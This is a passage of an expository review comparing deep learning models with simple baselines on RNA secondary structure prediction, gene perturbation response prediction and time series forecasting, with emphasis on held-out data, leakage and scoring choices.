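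This baseline is simple in that it uses a fixed catalogue of energies, whereas UFold, a network from 2021, has 8.6 million learned parameters. But the catalogue comes from laborious melting experiments on short synthetic RNAs (Sacco, Bussi and Sanguinetti, 2026, *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction*), and researchers later refined it with known structures. The baseline therefore relies on outside knowledge, unlike a Markov chain, which contains only counts from its training data.

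The method's running time grows with the cube of the strand's length, so a strand twice as long takes about eight times as long to fold. Standard versions can't predict pseudoknots, in which a base inside a loop pairs with one outside it, so that pairs cross.

### Holding out whole families

An RNA family is a set of RNAs that descend from a common ancestor and share a structure. Rfam, the largest database of RNA families, lists 4,178 of them, each with a consensus structure. If a new RNA belongs to one of these families, biologists can align it to its relatives and read off an accurate structure. Szikszai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for RNA secondary structure determination*, therefore see single-sequence predictors as useful mainly for new families and synthetic RNAs. A model's score on families it has already seen is weak evidence of how well it predicts structures for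 either group.

The main early test of this was *Deep learning models for RNA secondary structure prediction (probably) do not generalize* (Szikszai, Wise and colleagues, 2022). It used 3,865 RNAs from nine families in ArchiveII, a standard collection. A small convolutional network estimated how likely each base was to be paired, and RNAstructure used the estimates as an extra energy term. Szikszai and colleagues first split the RNAs at random into five parts and tested on each in turn. They then used what they call family-fold cross-validation, testing on each family in turn after training on the other eight. They also retrained two published networks, MXfold2 and UFold, this way. The table gives the mean F1 over the nine families.

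| Model | Random split | Held-out family |
|---|---|---|
| RNAstructure alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RNAstructure with the small network | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MXfold2 | not tested | 0.51 |
| UFold | not tested | 0.44 |

On 5S ribosomal RNA, the largest family, the small network's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.46, while RNAstructure alone scored 0.63. The score on the held-out 5S family stayed poor throughout training, so training for too long didn't cause the drop.

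Sacco and colleagues give a 36% fall in score from the random split to the held-out families, a figure from the 2022 paper. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.50, which is a 31% drop. The 36% comes from dividing the difference by the average of the two scores. Either way, adding the network to RNAstructure made its predictions worse on new families.

Szikszai and colleagues acknowledge that their test was hard, because eight families are very few to learn from. They could retrain only two of the eight published methods they examined, often because the training code was missing or broken. UFold's average includes an F1 of 0.80 on telomerase RNA, far above its next best score of 0.53. The telomerase score is hard to explain, since later networks score almost nothing on this family.

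### Why filtering by sequence similarity failed

Most developers had tried to keep test RNAs separate from training RNAs by removing similar sequences, often at 80% identity. This doesn't separate families, because evolution preserves an RNA's structure much better than its sequence. If a G changes to an A and its partner C changes to a U, the two bases still pair. Szikszai and colleagues show three transfer RNAs that are less than 60% identical and fold almost identically. An 80% filter would let one into the test set and leave the others in training.

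SPOT-RNA, a 2019 network, had a reported F1 of 0.58 against 0.49 for RNAfold, after filtering at 80% identity and a further sequence search. On a later set of new families, SPOT-RNA scored 0.60 and RNAfold 0.62. Qiu (2023) found in *Sequence similarity governs generalizability of de novo deep learning models* that networks do rapidly worse on unseen sequences as these become less like the training data. But a sequence filter doesn't remove relatives that share only a fold.

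In *Fair splits flip the leaderboard*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) started with 10 million Rfam sequences. Removing near-duplicate sequences left 5.7 million. Also removing RNAs with very similar structures left only 170,083, so about 97% of the apparently distinct sequences were structural near-repeats.

Splitting by family can still leave related RNAs in both the training and test sets. Rfam groups related families into clans, and two of the nine families in ArchiveII, transfer RNA and transfer-messenger RNA (tmRNA), belong to the same clan, so when one is held out, the model still trains on the other.

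### Language models trained on unlabelled RNA

Because few RNA structures are known, researchers began to pretrain large transformers on millions of RNA sequences without structural labels. These RNA language models learn to predict masked bases from the rest of the sequence. A masked base is easier to predict if the model can identify the base it pairs with, so pretraining may teach the model something about pairing.

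Zablocki, Bugnon and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction*, compared six of these models. They froze each one and trained the same small network on top to predict base pairs. The table gives the median F1 of the two best models and of LinearPartition-V, an energy-based program.

| Test | LinearPartition-V | ERNIE-RNA | RiNALMo |
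|---|---|---|---|
| ArchiveII, random split | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| bpRNA, similar sequences removed | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| bpRNA-new, new families | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 62 structures solved by X-ray | 0.67 | below 0.40 | below 0.40 |

The language models lose their lead on new families. The last row is a hard test for any network because only 150 structures were available for training. Even so, a plain encoding of the four bases did about as well there as the language models, so pretraining added almost nothing.

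Holding out the ArchiveII families gave a more balanced result. ERNIE-RNA and RiNALMo beat the energy method in four of nine families, tied with it in two, and lost in three. Their widest lead was on tmRNA, at 0.73 to 0.42. But two of their four wins were on tmRNA and transfer RNA, which share a clan. Zablocki and colleagues also point out that the energy method's designers learned from known RNAs, and you can't remove a family from their knowledge as you can from a network's training set.

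Newer language models do much better. In *RIBOSPAN*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested their 1.6-billion-parameter model of the same name and LIMBER, another recent model, by holding out each family in turn. They trained the language models further on the known structures instead of freezing them. Their comparison doesn't include an energy-based program, so the table below adds RNAstructure and MXfold2 scores from Szikszai and colleagues (2022), who used the same number of RNAs from each family and the same one-position tolerance.

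| Held-out family | RNAs | RNAstructure | MXfold2 (2022) | LIMBER | RIBOSPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5S ribosomal | 1,283 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Signal recognition particle | 918 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Transfer RNA | 557 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| tmRNA | 462 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| RNase P | 454 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Group I intron | 74 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
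| 16S ribosomal | 67 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Telomerase | 35 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 23S ribosomal | 15 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Both language models beat RNAstructure in eight of the nine families, usually by a wide margin, so the 2022 conclusion no longer holds on this test. The language models also predict many pseudoknots. For crossing pairs in tmRNA, RIBOSPAN's F1 is 0.83, against 0.24 for IPknot, a program designed to find such pairs.

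The exception is telomerase RNA, on which both nearly fail. *RiNALMo* (2024), which argues that language models generalise well to new families, reports 0.12 on this family. Telomerase RNAs are the longest in the collection, averaging 438 bases, and are rare in every dataset. Only 35 of the 3,865 RNAs are telomerase RNAs, so they hardly affect RIBOSPAN's overall average of 0.83. The average falls to 0.74 when each family counts equally.

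It is also unclear how new the other eight families are, because Wang and colleagues kept each family's structures out of training but not its sequences. RIBOSPAN's 67.6 million pretraining sequences include 30.7 million ribosomal RNAs, 6.1 million transfer RNAs and about 480,000 signal recognition particle RNAs. This is a fair test of folding a family with many known sequences and no known structure. It is weaker evidence about an RNA with no known relatives, because the pretraining data would contain no similar sequences.

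### Unfamiliar groups and solved structures

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, built from the 170,083 RNAs, covers far more families than ArchiveII. Besides an ordinary test set, it has three sets of unfamiliar RNAs. One contains RNAs with complex structures that fit no standard class, another comes from clans absent from training, and the third comes from families found in too few genomes to split properly. The table gives the F1 of some of the 17 predictors in their main comparison, and its last column gives the mean of the three unfamiliar sets.

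| Predictor | Type | Ordinary test | Unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiNALMo, largest version | language model | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| ERNIE-RNA | language model | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| BPfold | network, no language model | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| SPOT-RNA | network, no language model | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| EternaFold | energy-style model fitted to data | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| RNAfold | measured energies | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| MXfold2 | network plus energies | 0.27 | 0.16 |

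The average score of the six language models falls from 0.67 to 0.18 on unfamiliar RNAs. The average for the eight programs that compute a fold by optimisation, mostly from energies or fitted scores, falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. The optimisation programs therefore overtake the language models, but a neural network, BPfold, has the best score on unfamiliar RNAs. It beats RNAfold on the first two unfamiliar sets and ties with it on the third.

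All the scores on unfamiliar RNAs are low, and errors in the reference structures may be part of the reason. Szikszai and colleagues (2026) warn that some Rfam families contain as few as two sequences, with a structure predicted by a program such as RNAalifold and not confirmed by experiment. RNAalifold uses folding energies, so such errors would tend to favour the energy method.

Their own benchmark avoids the problem by using only experimentally determined structures. It has 89 from the Protein Data Bank, in 47 groups, none with a detectable relation to any Rfam family. EternaFold had the highest mean F1, 0.758, followed by MXfold2 with 0.742. RNAstructure and the similar ViennaRNA package scored slightly lower, but the differences were far from significant. Among the pure networks, RNA-FM scored 0.710, SPOT-RNA 0.702 and RiNALMo 0.544, which was significantly worse than every other method.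 SPOT-RNA would have scored 0.743 if the benchmark had included structures from its training data. With at most 47 groups, the benchmark could easily miss a modest real difference, so the result is better read as a tie than as a win for either side.

The same paper includes a much simpler baseline for a related task. Laboratories can treat RNA with chemicals that react mostly with unpaired bases, and a transformer called RibonanzaNet predicts the strength of the reaction at each base. Szikszai and colleagues compared it with a rule that always predicts the median reaction for the base's letter (A, C, G or U), which takes only four numbers per dataset. They used 2,678 stretches of RNA from two viruses, a bacterium and humans. The network clearly won on some datasets but tied or lost on others. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, because its medians came from the test data and some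 of the experiments used different chemicals from those in the network's training data.

Long RNAs are also hard for networks. De Lajarte, Martin des Taillades and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse database and machine learning model to narrow the generalization gap*, tested predictors on long RNAs that don't code for proteins, mostly 1,000 to 2,000 bases long. RNAstructure scored 0.49 and UFold 0.16. After retraining on a larger and more varied collection of structures, UFold reached 0.35, and their own network, eFold, reached 0.44. More varied data closed most of the gap. But the reference structures for these RNAs came from RNAstructure guided by chemical data, which gives RNAstructure an advantage. eFold's training data also included about 227,000 structures that RNAstructure had predicted from sequence alone.

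### Combining energies with learning

Hybrid models keep the dynamic programming and change the scores that go into it. MXfold2 adds the outputs of a neural network to the measured energies, and its training penalises outputs that are far from those energies. EternaFold has no deep network and uses the same kind of recursion as the energy model, but fits the parameters to data, including many synthetic RNAs designed by players of an online game.

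MXfold2's results are uneven. It tied with the energy method on the 89 solved structures, but it lost to RNAstructure in eight of nine held-out families in 2022 and scored about half as high as RNAfold on the unfamiliar sets of Chen and colleagues. *PlanarFold*, which introduces a folding simulation with 45 energy parameters, ranks MXfold2 first among eleven tools, with a median F1 of 0.818 to PlanarFold's 0.770. The paper attributes the lead partly to the penalty and to MXfold2's network of about 47,000 parameters, which is small enough to overfit less than its rivals.

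EternaFold is more consistent. It scored slightly higher than RNAfold on the unfamiliar sets and beat RNAstructure on fragments of viral RNA, 0.77 against 0.71, but was slightly behind on the long RNAs, 0.46 against 0.49. Its high score on the solved structures may be inflated, because many of those are synthetic RNAs that may resemble its training data.

Illman and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there is no evidence of any deep network generalising well enough without heavy constraints from thermodynamics. If a held-out family counts as new even when its sequences were in the pretraining data, this claim is too strong, because RIBOSPAN generalises to eight of nine held-out families without such constraints. For RNAs with no known relatives, the evidence so far supports their claim.

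Other researchers are using deep learning tools to improve the energy method. In work that Szikszai and colleagues review, Krueger and colleagues refit the measured energies by running gradient descent through the dynamic programming. They weighted every RNA family equally so that large families wouldn't dominate. Pratap and colleagues trained a model with only 21 parameters on natural RNA sequences, without showing it any structures. It learned the pairing rules and was about as accurate as energy-based predictors trained on known structures.

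## Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes not yet tried

Biologists can activate or silence a chosen gene in a living cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which makes about 200 million pairs, so researchers train models to predict the results of experiments nobody has run. A 2025 comparison found that seven networks did no better than simple baselines. Larger datasets and newer models have since overturned part of that result. For genes that no training experiment altered, some models now clearly beat predicting the average response, though mostly by feeding knowledge of gene interactions into a simple predictor. For pairs of genes, adding the separate effects of the two genes is still hard to beat. In new cell types, copying a measured effect from another cell type beats the networks on some scores.

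### A cell as a list of genes

The experiments use CRISPR, a tool that can target any chosen gene. One version activates the gene and another, CRISPRi, silences it. Sequencing then counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, which shows how active the gene is (its expression). Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after the change. Instead, they subtract the average expression in untreated control cells from the average in altered cells, and the difference is the response.

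The genes in a cell have no natural order, but the best-known models are transformers that treat a cell as a list of gene tokens. Geneformer ranks a cell's genes by expression and takes the top 2,048 as its input sequence. scGPT, pretrained on 33 million cells, sorts each gene's expression level into a bin before processing it. Researchers hope that a model that has learned which genes work together can predict what happens when one of them changes.

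Both kinds of novelty from the first section occur here. A pair of altered genes is a new arrangement if the training data include each gene altered alone. A gene never altered in the training data is an unseen part.

### Pairs of genes and the additive rule

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other networks (GEARS and CPA). Geneformer, scBERT and UCE were not built for this task, so the researchers added a linear layer to predict gene expression from their output. They asked the developers of all the models to review the code.

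For pairs, they used a screen by Norman and colleagues in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. It contains 100 genes activated alone and 124 activated pairs, with the expression of 19,264 genes. The networks trained on all 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, and the test used the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. The error is the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 genes most active in control cells:

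error = √( Σ (predicted − observed)² )

There were two baselines. The no-change guess predicts the control cell every time. The additive rule adds the two single-gene responses to the control:

prediction for A and B = (expression with A) + (expression with B) − (control)

The values are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the changes. If A doubles a gene's output and B triples it, the rule predicts that together they increase it sixfold. The example below applies the rule to invented log values for three genes.

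| Gene measured | Control | A activated | B activated | Additive prediction | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Y | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Z | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The additive rule misses by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a total error of √0.27 = 0.52. The no-change guess misses by 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives a total error of 1.74.

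All seven networks had a substantially larger error than the additive rule. The result was the same with other sets of genes and with Pearson delta, the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed change from control. The additive rule uses the measured effects of both genes, but the networks trained on those measurements plus 62 gene pairs.

The effect on gene Z is a genetic interaction, because activating both genes has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. It is a buffering interaction because the combined effect is weaker than the sum; in a synergistic interaction it is stronger. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. The additive rule can't predict any of them, so a network could improve on it here. The researchers ranked each model's predictions by their distance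 from the additive expectation and checked how many of the top ones were real interactions.

None of the networks beat the no-change guess. That guess does better than it sounds because it differs most from the additive rule where the single effects are large, and always in the buffering direction. Buffering interactions were about four times as common as synergistic ones. The networks also predicted mostly buffering, and their rare predictions of synergy were seldom right. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same output for every alteration.

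### Genes that no training experiment altered

The additive rule doesn't work for a gene whose effect nobody has measured. Here Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three CRISPRi screens, two in K562 cells and one in RPE1, a line of retinal cells. One baseline predicted the average expression over all alterations in training. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the expression of each measured gene under each alteration, and b holds each measured gene's average expression. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P does the same for each altered gene, and W is a small matrix fitted to the training data. The ten numbers come from a principal component analysis of the training data, which summarises how genes vary together. The model therefore predicts similar effects from silencing either of two genes whose expression rises and falls together.

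No network consistently beat the average or the linear model. When the linear model used the gene descriptions learned by scGPT and scFoundation as G, it beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. Only a linear model whose P came from a screen in the other cell line consistently beat everything else, so data from altered cells helped more than data from millions of unaltered ones.

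Earlier papers had reported success partly because their baselines were weak. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's own benchmark seems to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this problem by having a language model write the baselines.

Other groups reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report a simple baseline that beats the leading deep networks. In *Systema*, a benchmark of ten datasets, predicting the average response does about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. But the 2025 comparison used only four datasets, all of them from earlier papers, and its three-day cap on training limited scFoundation to five passes through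 the data.

### Whether the scores reward an average guess

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argue that the usual scores are at fault. Their first objection is that control cells can differ from all altered cells in the same way, so the average response resembles every response. Suppose a model predicts the average for one alteration, with these invented changes from control:

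| Gene measured | Average over all alterations | True change for this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 |

Predicting the average altered cell gives a Pearson delta of 0.92, although it misses the only effect specific to this alteration. If the researcher subtracts the average altered cell instead of the control cell, the true change becomes 0, 0, 0, +1 and the prediction becomes all zeros, which earns no credit. Mejia and colleagues varied the size of the difference between the control cell and the average altered cell in two real datasets. The larger this difference was, the better the average prediction scored, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 between the size of the difference and the score.

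Their second objection is that most alterations affect few genes. In the table, the mean squared error of the average guess is 0.25, but if the other genes were right and there were 1,000 in all, it would be 0.001. They propose a weighted error instead:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (observedᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

The weights add up to one and are largest for the genes that best distinguish this alteration from all the others.

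One check of the scores used half the cells from each alteration to predict the other half, which should be close to the best possible prediction. On one CRISPRi screen, this prediction ranked last by unweighted error, below both the average guess and the control cell. With only 32 cells in each half, sampling noise added more to the error than the real signal removed. The weighted error ranked the predictions in the expected order.

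Weighting also helps in training. When Mejia and colleagues trained GEARS on the weighted error, its median weighted R² on unseen gene pairs rose from −0.068 to 0.555; the average guess scores about zero on this measure. But they didn't include the additive rule in that comparison, so the gain doesn't show that GEARS beats it. For unseen genes the improvement was smaller, and GEARS overtook the average guess only on the 5% of alterations that changed the most genes.

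Miller and colleagues extended the argument to 14 datasets and 13 scores in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. On scores that separate good predictions from uninformative ones, the networks beat the average, the control and the linear model, but they beat the additive rule only in some cases.

In their slides *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) accept that shared differences from control inflate Pearson delta, but they see drawbacks in the alternatives. For example, a score that covers only the most changed genes can't penalise a model for predicting changes in genes that stay the same. They also repeat that every network did worse than the no-change guess at finding interactions.

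The objections about scores are strongest for unseen genes, where the baseline was an average. They matter less for gene pairs, because the additive rule makes a different prediction for each pair rather than using an average.

### Larger screens and newer models

*Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 600 models on unseen genes. It too found no clear gain over simple baselines on the single-gene part of the Norman data. But on screens of four cell lines, with more than 2,000 silenced genes in each, some models did much better than guessing the average. The main error measure was an unweighted distance, so this result doesn't depend on the new scores.

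Their main method takes a description of each gene from a pretrained model and predicts a new gene's effect from the measured effects of its nearest neighbours. The best descriptions came from networks of known interactions between genes and proteins, from annotations of gene function and from text about genes. In K562 cells, the best one closed 77% of the gap between the error of the average guess and the estimated error of the experiment. A model that combined many descriptions reached the estimated experimental error in two of the four cell lines.

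These results count against the broad claim that pretraining doesn't help, but simple predictors also did well. GEARS and three kinds of generative network did not beat the nearest-neighbour method when it used the best description. Descriptions from scGPT beat a principal component analysis of control cells but did worse than descriptions from interaction networks.

Averages over a whole test set may also hide neural networks' gains over simple baselines. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* scores each genetic alteration by how much of the achievable accuracy a simple baseline captures. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the alterations and left about 30% largely unsolved. On the unsolved ones, the networks scGPT, GEARS and PRESAGE were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not the size of the response. Some of this improvement could be a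 selection effect, because other methods tend to look better on cases selected for one method's failure, even if they are no better overall.

For pairs of genetic changes, a newer network beats the additive rule on some scores. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) introduces a feed-forward network without attention that also uses interaction networks, gene text and protein sequences. It trains only on single-gene changes. To predict the effect of a pair, it applies one change and then the other, in both orders, and averages the two results. The table compares it with the additive rule on 111 pairs from the Norman screen.

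| Score | OCCAM | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson delta (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.0123 | 0.0147 |
| Overlap in the genes that changed most (higher is better) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The additive rule was also better at telling the pairs apart. OCCAM's gain in Pearson delta was 0.026 on the pairs that departed most from the additive rule and 0.013 on those that followed it closely. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from learning interactions. The additive rule adds the measurement noise of two experiments, so a network that smooths out noise could beat it without learning any interactions.

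The 2025 result therefore still holds for the networks it tested on pairs, where even the best newer model is only slightly better than the simple baseline, and only on some scores. It no longer holds for pretrained models in general on unseen genes, because predictions based on good descriptions of genes are clearly better than predicting the average. It is still doubtful that a transformer trained on unaltered cells adds much once those descriptions are available.

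### Transfer between cell types

A screen in one cell type is most useful if its results carry over to others. A simple baseline predicts that a cell type will respond to a genetic alteration as other cell types did. Bendidi and colleagues compared OCCAM with this baseline in three tests. In the first, the training data included the liver cell line HepG2 and the tested alterations, but not those alterations in HepG2. OCCAM did better, with a Pearson delta of 0.400 against the baseline's 0.233.

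The other two tests used cell lines that were absent from the predictor's training: K562 and H1, a line of embryonic stem cells measured with a different laboratory method. The copied response had a higher Pearson delta than OCCAM in both. OCCAM was better at identifying which alteration had caused a response, scoring 0.749 against 0.709 in K562 and 0.644 against 0.569 in H1 (chance is 0.5 for both). But all five networks in the study predicted expression levels in H1 poorly, with mean absolute errors between 0.142 and 0.200, compared with 0.014 for predicting the average control cell.

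Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, sorted the test alterations by novelty, much as the mobility studies sorted trips by overlap. They attached the transformer that makes the predictions in STATE, a recent model, to three pretrained models that encode the cells. They trained it on three cell lines and some of the alterations in a fourth, then tested it on the rest of the alterations in the fourth. An alteration counted as far from training if its response had a cosine distance above 0.5 from every training response in that cell line. The table gives the Pearson delta of the transformer and of a linear (ridge) regression on the same inputs.

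| Cell encoder | Transformer, all | Linear, all | Transformer, far | Linear, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

The average training response scored 0.257 on all alterations and 0.073 on the far ones. The linear model beat the transformer on the far alterations with every encoder, although all the scores there were poor. The linear model isn't entirely independent of the transformer, because its inputs include the description of each alteration that the transformer learned in training. Some of the drop on the far alterations may be noise, since a weak response is hard to measure and a noisy measurement won't closely resemble any other.

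The effect of silencing *RPL6*, a ribosomal gene, was easy to predict because the training data included other ribosomal genes with similar responses. No gene in training had a response similar to that of *SNAPC5*, and the prediction failed with all three encoders. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the distance from the predicted response to the nearest training response as a warning sign, which users can compute before an experiment. Accuracy fell as this distance grew, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 in magnitude. The relationship was weaker when they removed whole gene families from training.

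Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, tested transfer with the model, the controls and the rules for interpreting the results all fixed before they saw the test scores. Unlike the other tasks in this section, theirs used the measured expression of cells after CRISPRi to predict one number, the strength of the effect on the silenced gene itself. They trained small predictors on the output of a frozen Geneformer, using H1 cells from the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public benchmark.

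On new genes in the same screen, Geneformer's output explained 15% of the variance in effect strength, while random numbers in its place explained none. On two outside screens, in RPE1 and K562 cells, its predictions were worse than those from random numbers, with rank correlations between prediction and truth of −0.139 and −0.267, respectively.

Shoeibi and Yousefi also found that the number of cells measured predicted effect strength. On the H1 validation data, a linear model using only this count explained 43% of the variance, compared with 26% for four summaries of how strongly expression had changed. For the outside screens, they recalculated the effects with a fixed number of cells, so a model that had learned to use the count in H1 could no longer benefit from it. This may explain part of the failure to transfer.

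## Forecasting time series recorded after the model was trained

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly power demand or monthly unemployment, and a forecaster predicts the next values. The leading forecasters are now foundation models, which train on billions of data points from many sources and then forecast a new series without further training. Researchers can test them on measurements taken after training, which the models cannot have memorised. In 2022, a one-layer linear model beat the transformers of the day on the standard datasets. Foundation models have since clearly beaten simple methods on web traffic, weather and air quality recorded in 2026. They have not clearly beaten them on exchange rates, US economic statistics or, in one small test, electricity.

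### A linear layer against five transformers

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published a string of transformers for forecasting hundreds of steps ahead, including Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with a single linear layer:

x̂ = W x

Here x holds the last L values of a series, x̂ holds the forecast for the next T steps, and W is a matrix of weights with T rows and L columns. Each forecast is a weighted sum of recent values. Suppose the last three values are 10, 12 and 14. The weights (0, 0, 1) give 14, which repeats the last value. The weights (0, −1, 2) give −12 + 28 = 16, which continues the trend. With 24 hourly values, a weight of 1 on the oldest and 0 on the rest gives the seasonal naive forecast for the next hour. Training chooses the weights that best fit the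 past data.

Zeng and colleagues also tried two variants. NLinear subtracts the last value from the input and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series shifts. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and applies a separate linear layer to each.

The nine datasets cover electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates, flu cases and the temperature of electrical equipment. The table gives the mean squared error for forecasts 96 steps ahead on four of them.

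| Dataset | Best linear model | FEDformer, best transformer | Repeat the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

The linear models had 20% to 50% less error in most comparisons, although on one of the equipment datasets they were almost level with FEDformer (0.374 against 0.376). On exchange rates, repeating the last value beat every transformer. The abstract claims that the linear models win in all cases, but in the results table Pyraformer has a lower mean squared error than any of them on the shortest flu forecast (1.420 against 1.683). That figure is almost certainly a misprint, because the same row gives Pyraformer's mean absolute error as 2.012, and the mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error (here 4.05).

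Zeng and colleagues blamed the transformers' poor results on attention, which relies on added position labels to represent order, whereas order carries most of the information in a list of plain numbers. They also thought that earlier papers had used weak baselines, which predicted one step at a time and used each prediction as input for the next, so errors accumulated over hundreds of steps. The transformers and the linear model predicted all the steps at once.

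Poor preprocessing may partly explain why the transformers lost. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) describes an idealised test in which each series gets whichever preprocessing suits it best, such as forecasting the changes between steps instead of the values. Informer's error fell by more than 75% compared with no preprocessing. A real forecaster couldn't always pick the best option, so this result is an upper limit on the gain.

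Later work made the linear baseline simpler and stronger. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) proved that several popular variants are equivalent to ordinary linear regression, which can be solved exactly instead of trained step by step. The exact solution forecast better than the trained versions in 72% of the test settings. In 2025, *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reported that a carefully tuned linear regression beat both iTransformer, a newer transformer, and Chronos Base, an Amazon foundation model that turns the values of a series into tokens and predicts them as a language model predicts words. Chronos Base is a first-generation model, and Amazon has since released Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* reports that a linear model on top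 of a principal component analysis is competitive with leading foundation models.

### Scaled error

The mean squared error depends on the units, so a study of many series needs a score that puts them on one scale. The usual choice is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = (average of |actual − forecast| over the test period) / (average of |y_t − y_{t−m}| over the history)

Here y_t is the value at time t and m is the length of the season, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle, or 1 if there is no season. The denominator is the average error that the seasonal naive forecast would have made on past data.

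Suppose a shop records its morning and afternoon sales, so that m = 2, and the last six values are 10, 20, 12, 22, 11 and 23. The differences between each value and the one two places earlier are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The next day's sales are 13 and 24. The seasonal naive forecast is 11 and 23, which misses by 2 and 1, an average of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. A model that predicts 12 and 24 misses by 1 and 0, an average of 0.5, so its MASE is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The seasonal naive forecast can score above 1 if sales change more from day to day in the test period than they did in the history.

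MASE works badly on series that are mostly zeros. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulates demand for a product that sells in only about 30% of periods. Always predicting zero had a MASE of 0.668 to 0.718, depending on the length of the history, while TimesFM-3, Google's newest forecasting model, scored 0.683 to 0.780. Predicting zero scores better because the median minimises the absolute error and is at or near zero here, but a shop that used this forecast would never restock. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) finds the same problem with daily rainfall, where about 73% of days are dry. A Chronos model with 46 million parameters had a MASE of 0.6398, the same to four decimal places as always predicting no rain.

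### Why the test data must be newer than the model

Forecasting benchmarks and training collections draw on the same public archives. A model's training data may therefore include a benchmark series itself (direct leakage) or a closely related one, such as readings from a nearby gauge that recorded the same storms (indirect leakage). A high score could then come from generalisation or memorisation. Ebrahim and colleagues, citing *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), report that of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 foundation models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. This figure overstates the problem for any single model, because a dataset in one model's training data may be new to the others. But most developers only summarise their training data, so outsiders can't check which datasets are new to a given model.

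Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, therefore built a test from series that institutions publish continuously. They gave every method the data up to 1 January 2026 and scored its forecasts of what followed, over 14 days, 13 weeks, 8 months or 48 hours, depending on the group. They compared 13 methods:

- four classical ones, which they fitted to each series separately: seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA
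- three that they trained on each group of series: N-BEATS and an LSTM, which are neural networks, and LightGBM, which uses decision trees
- six foundation models: three versions of Chronos, two of TimesFM, and Moirai-2

Theta and AutoETS extrapolate smoothed versions of a series. AutoARIMA predicts each value, or each change between values, from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors, and chooses the number of terms automatically. The table gives the MASE of the best method of each kind.

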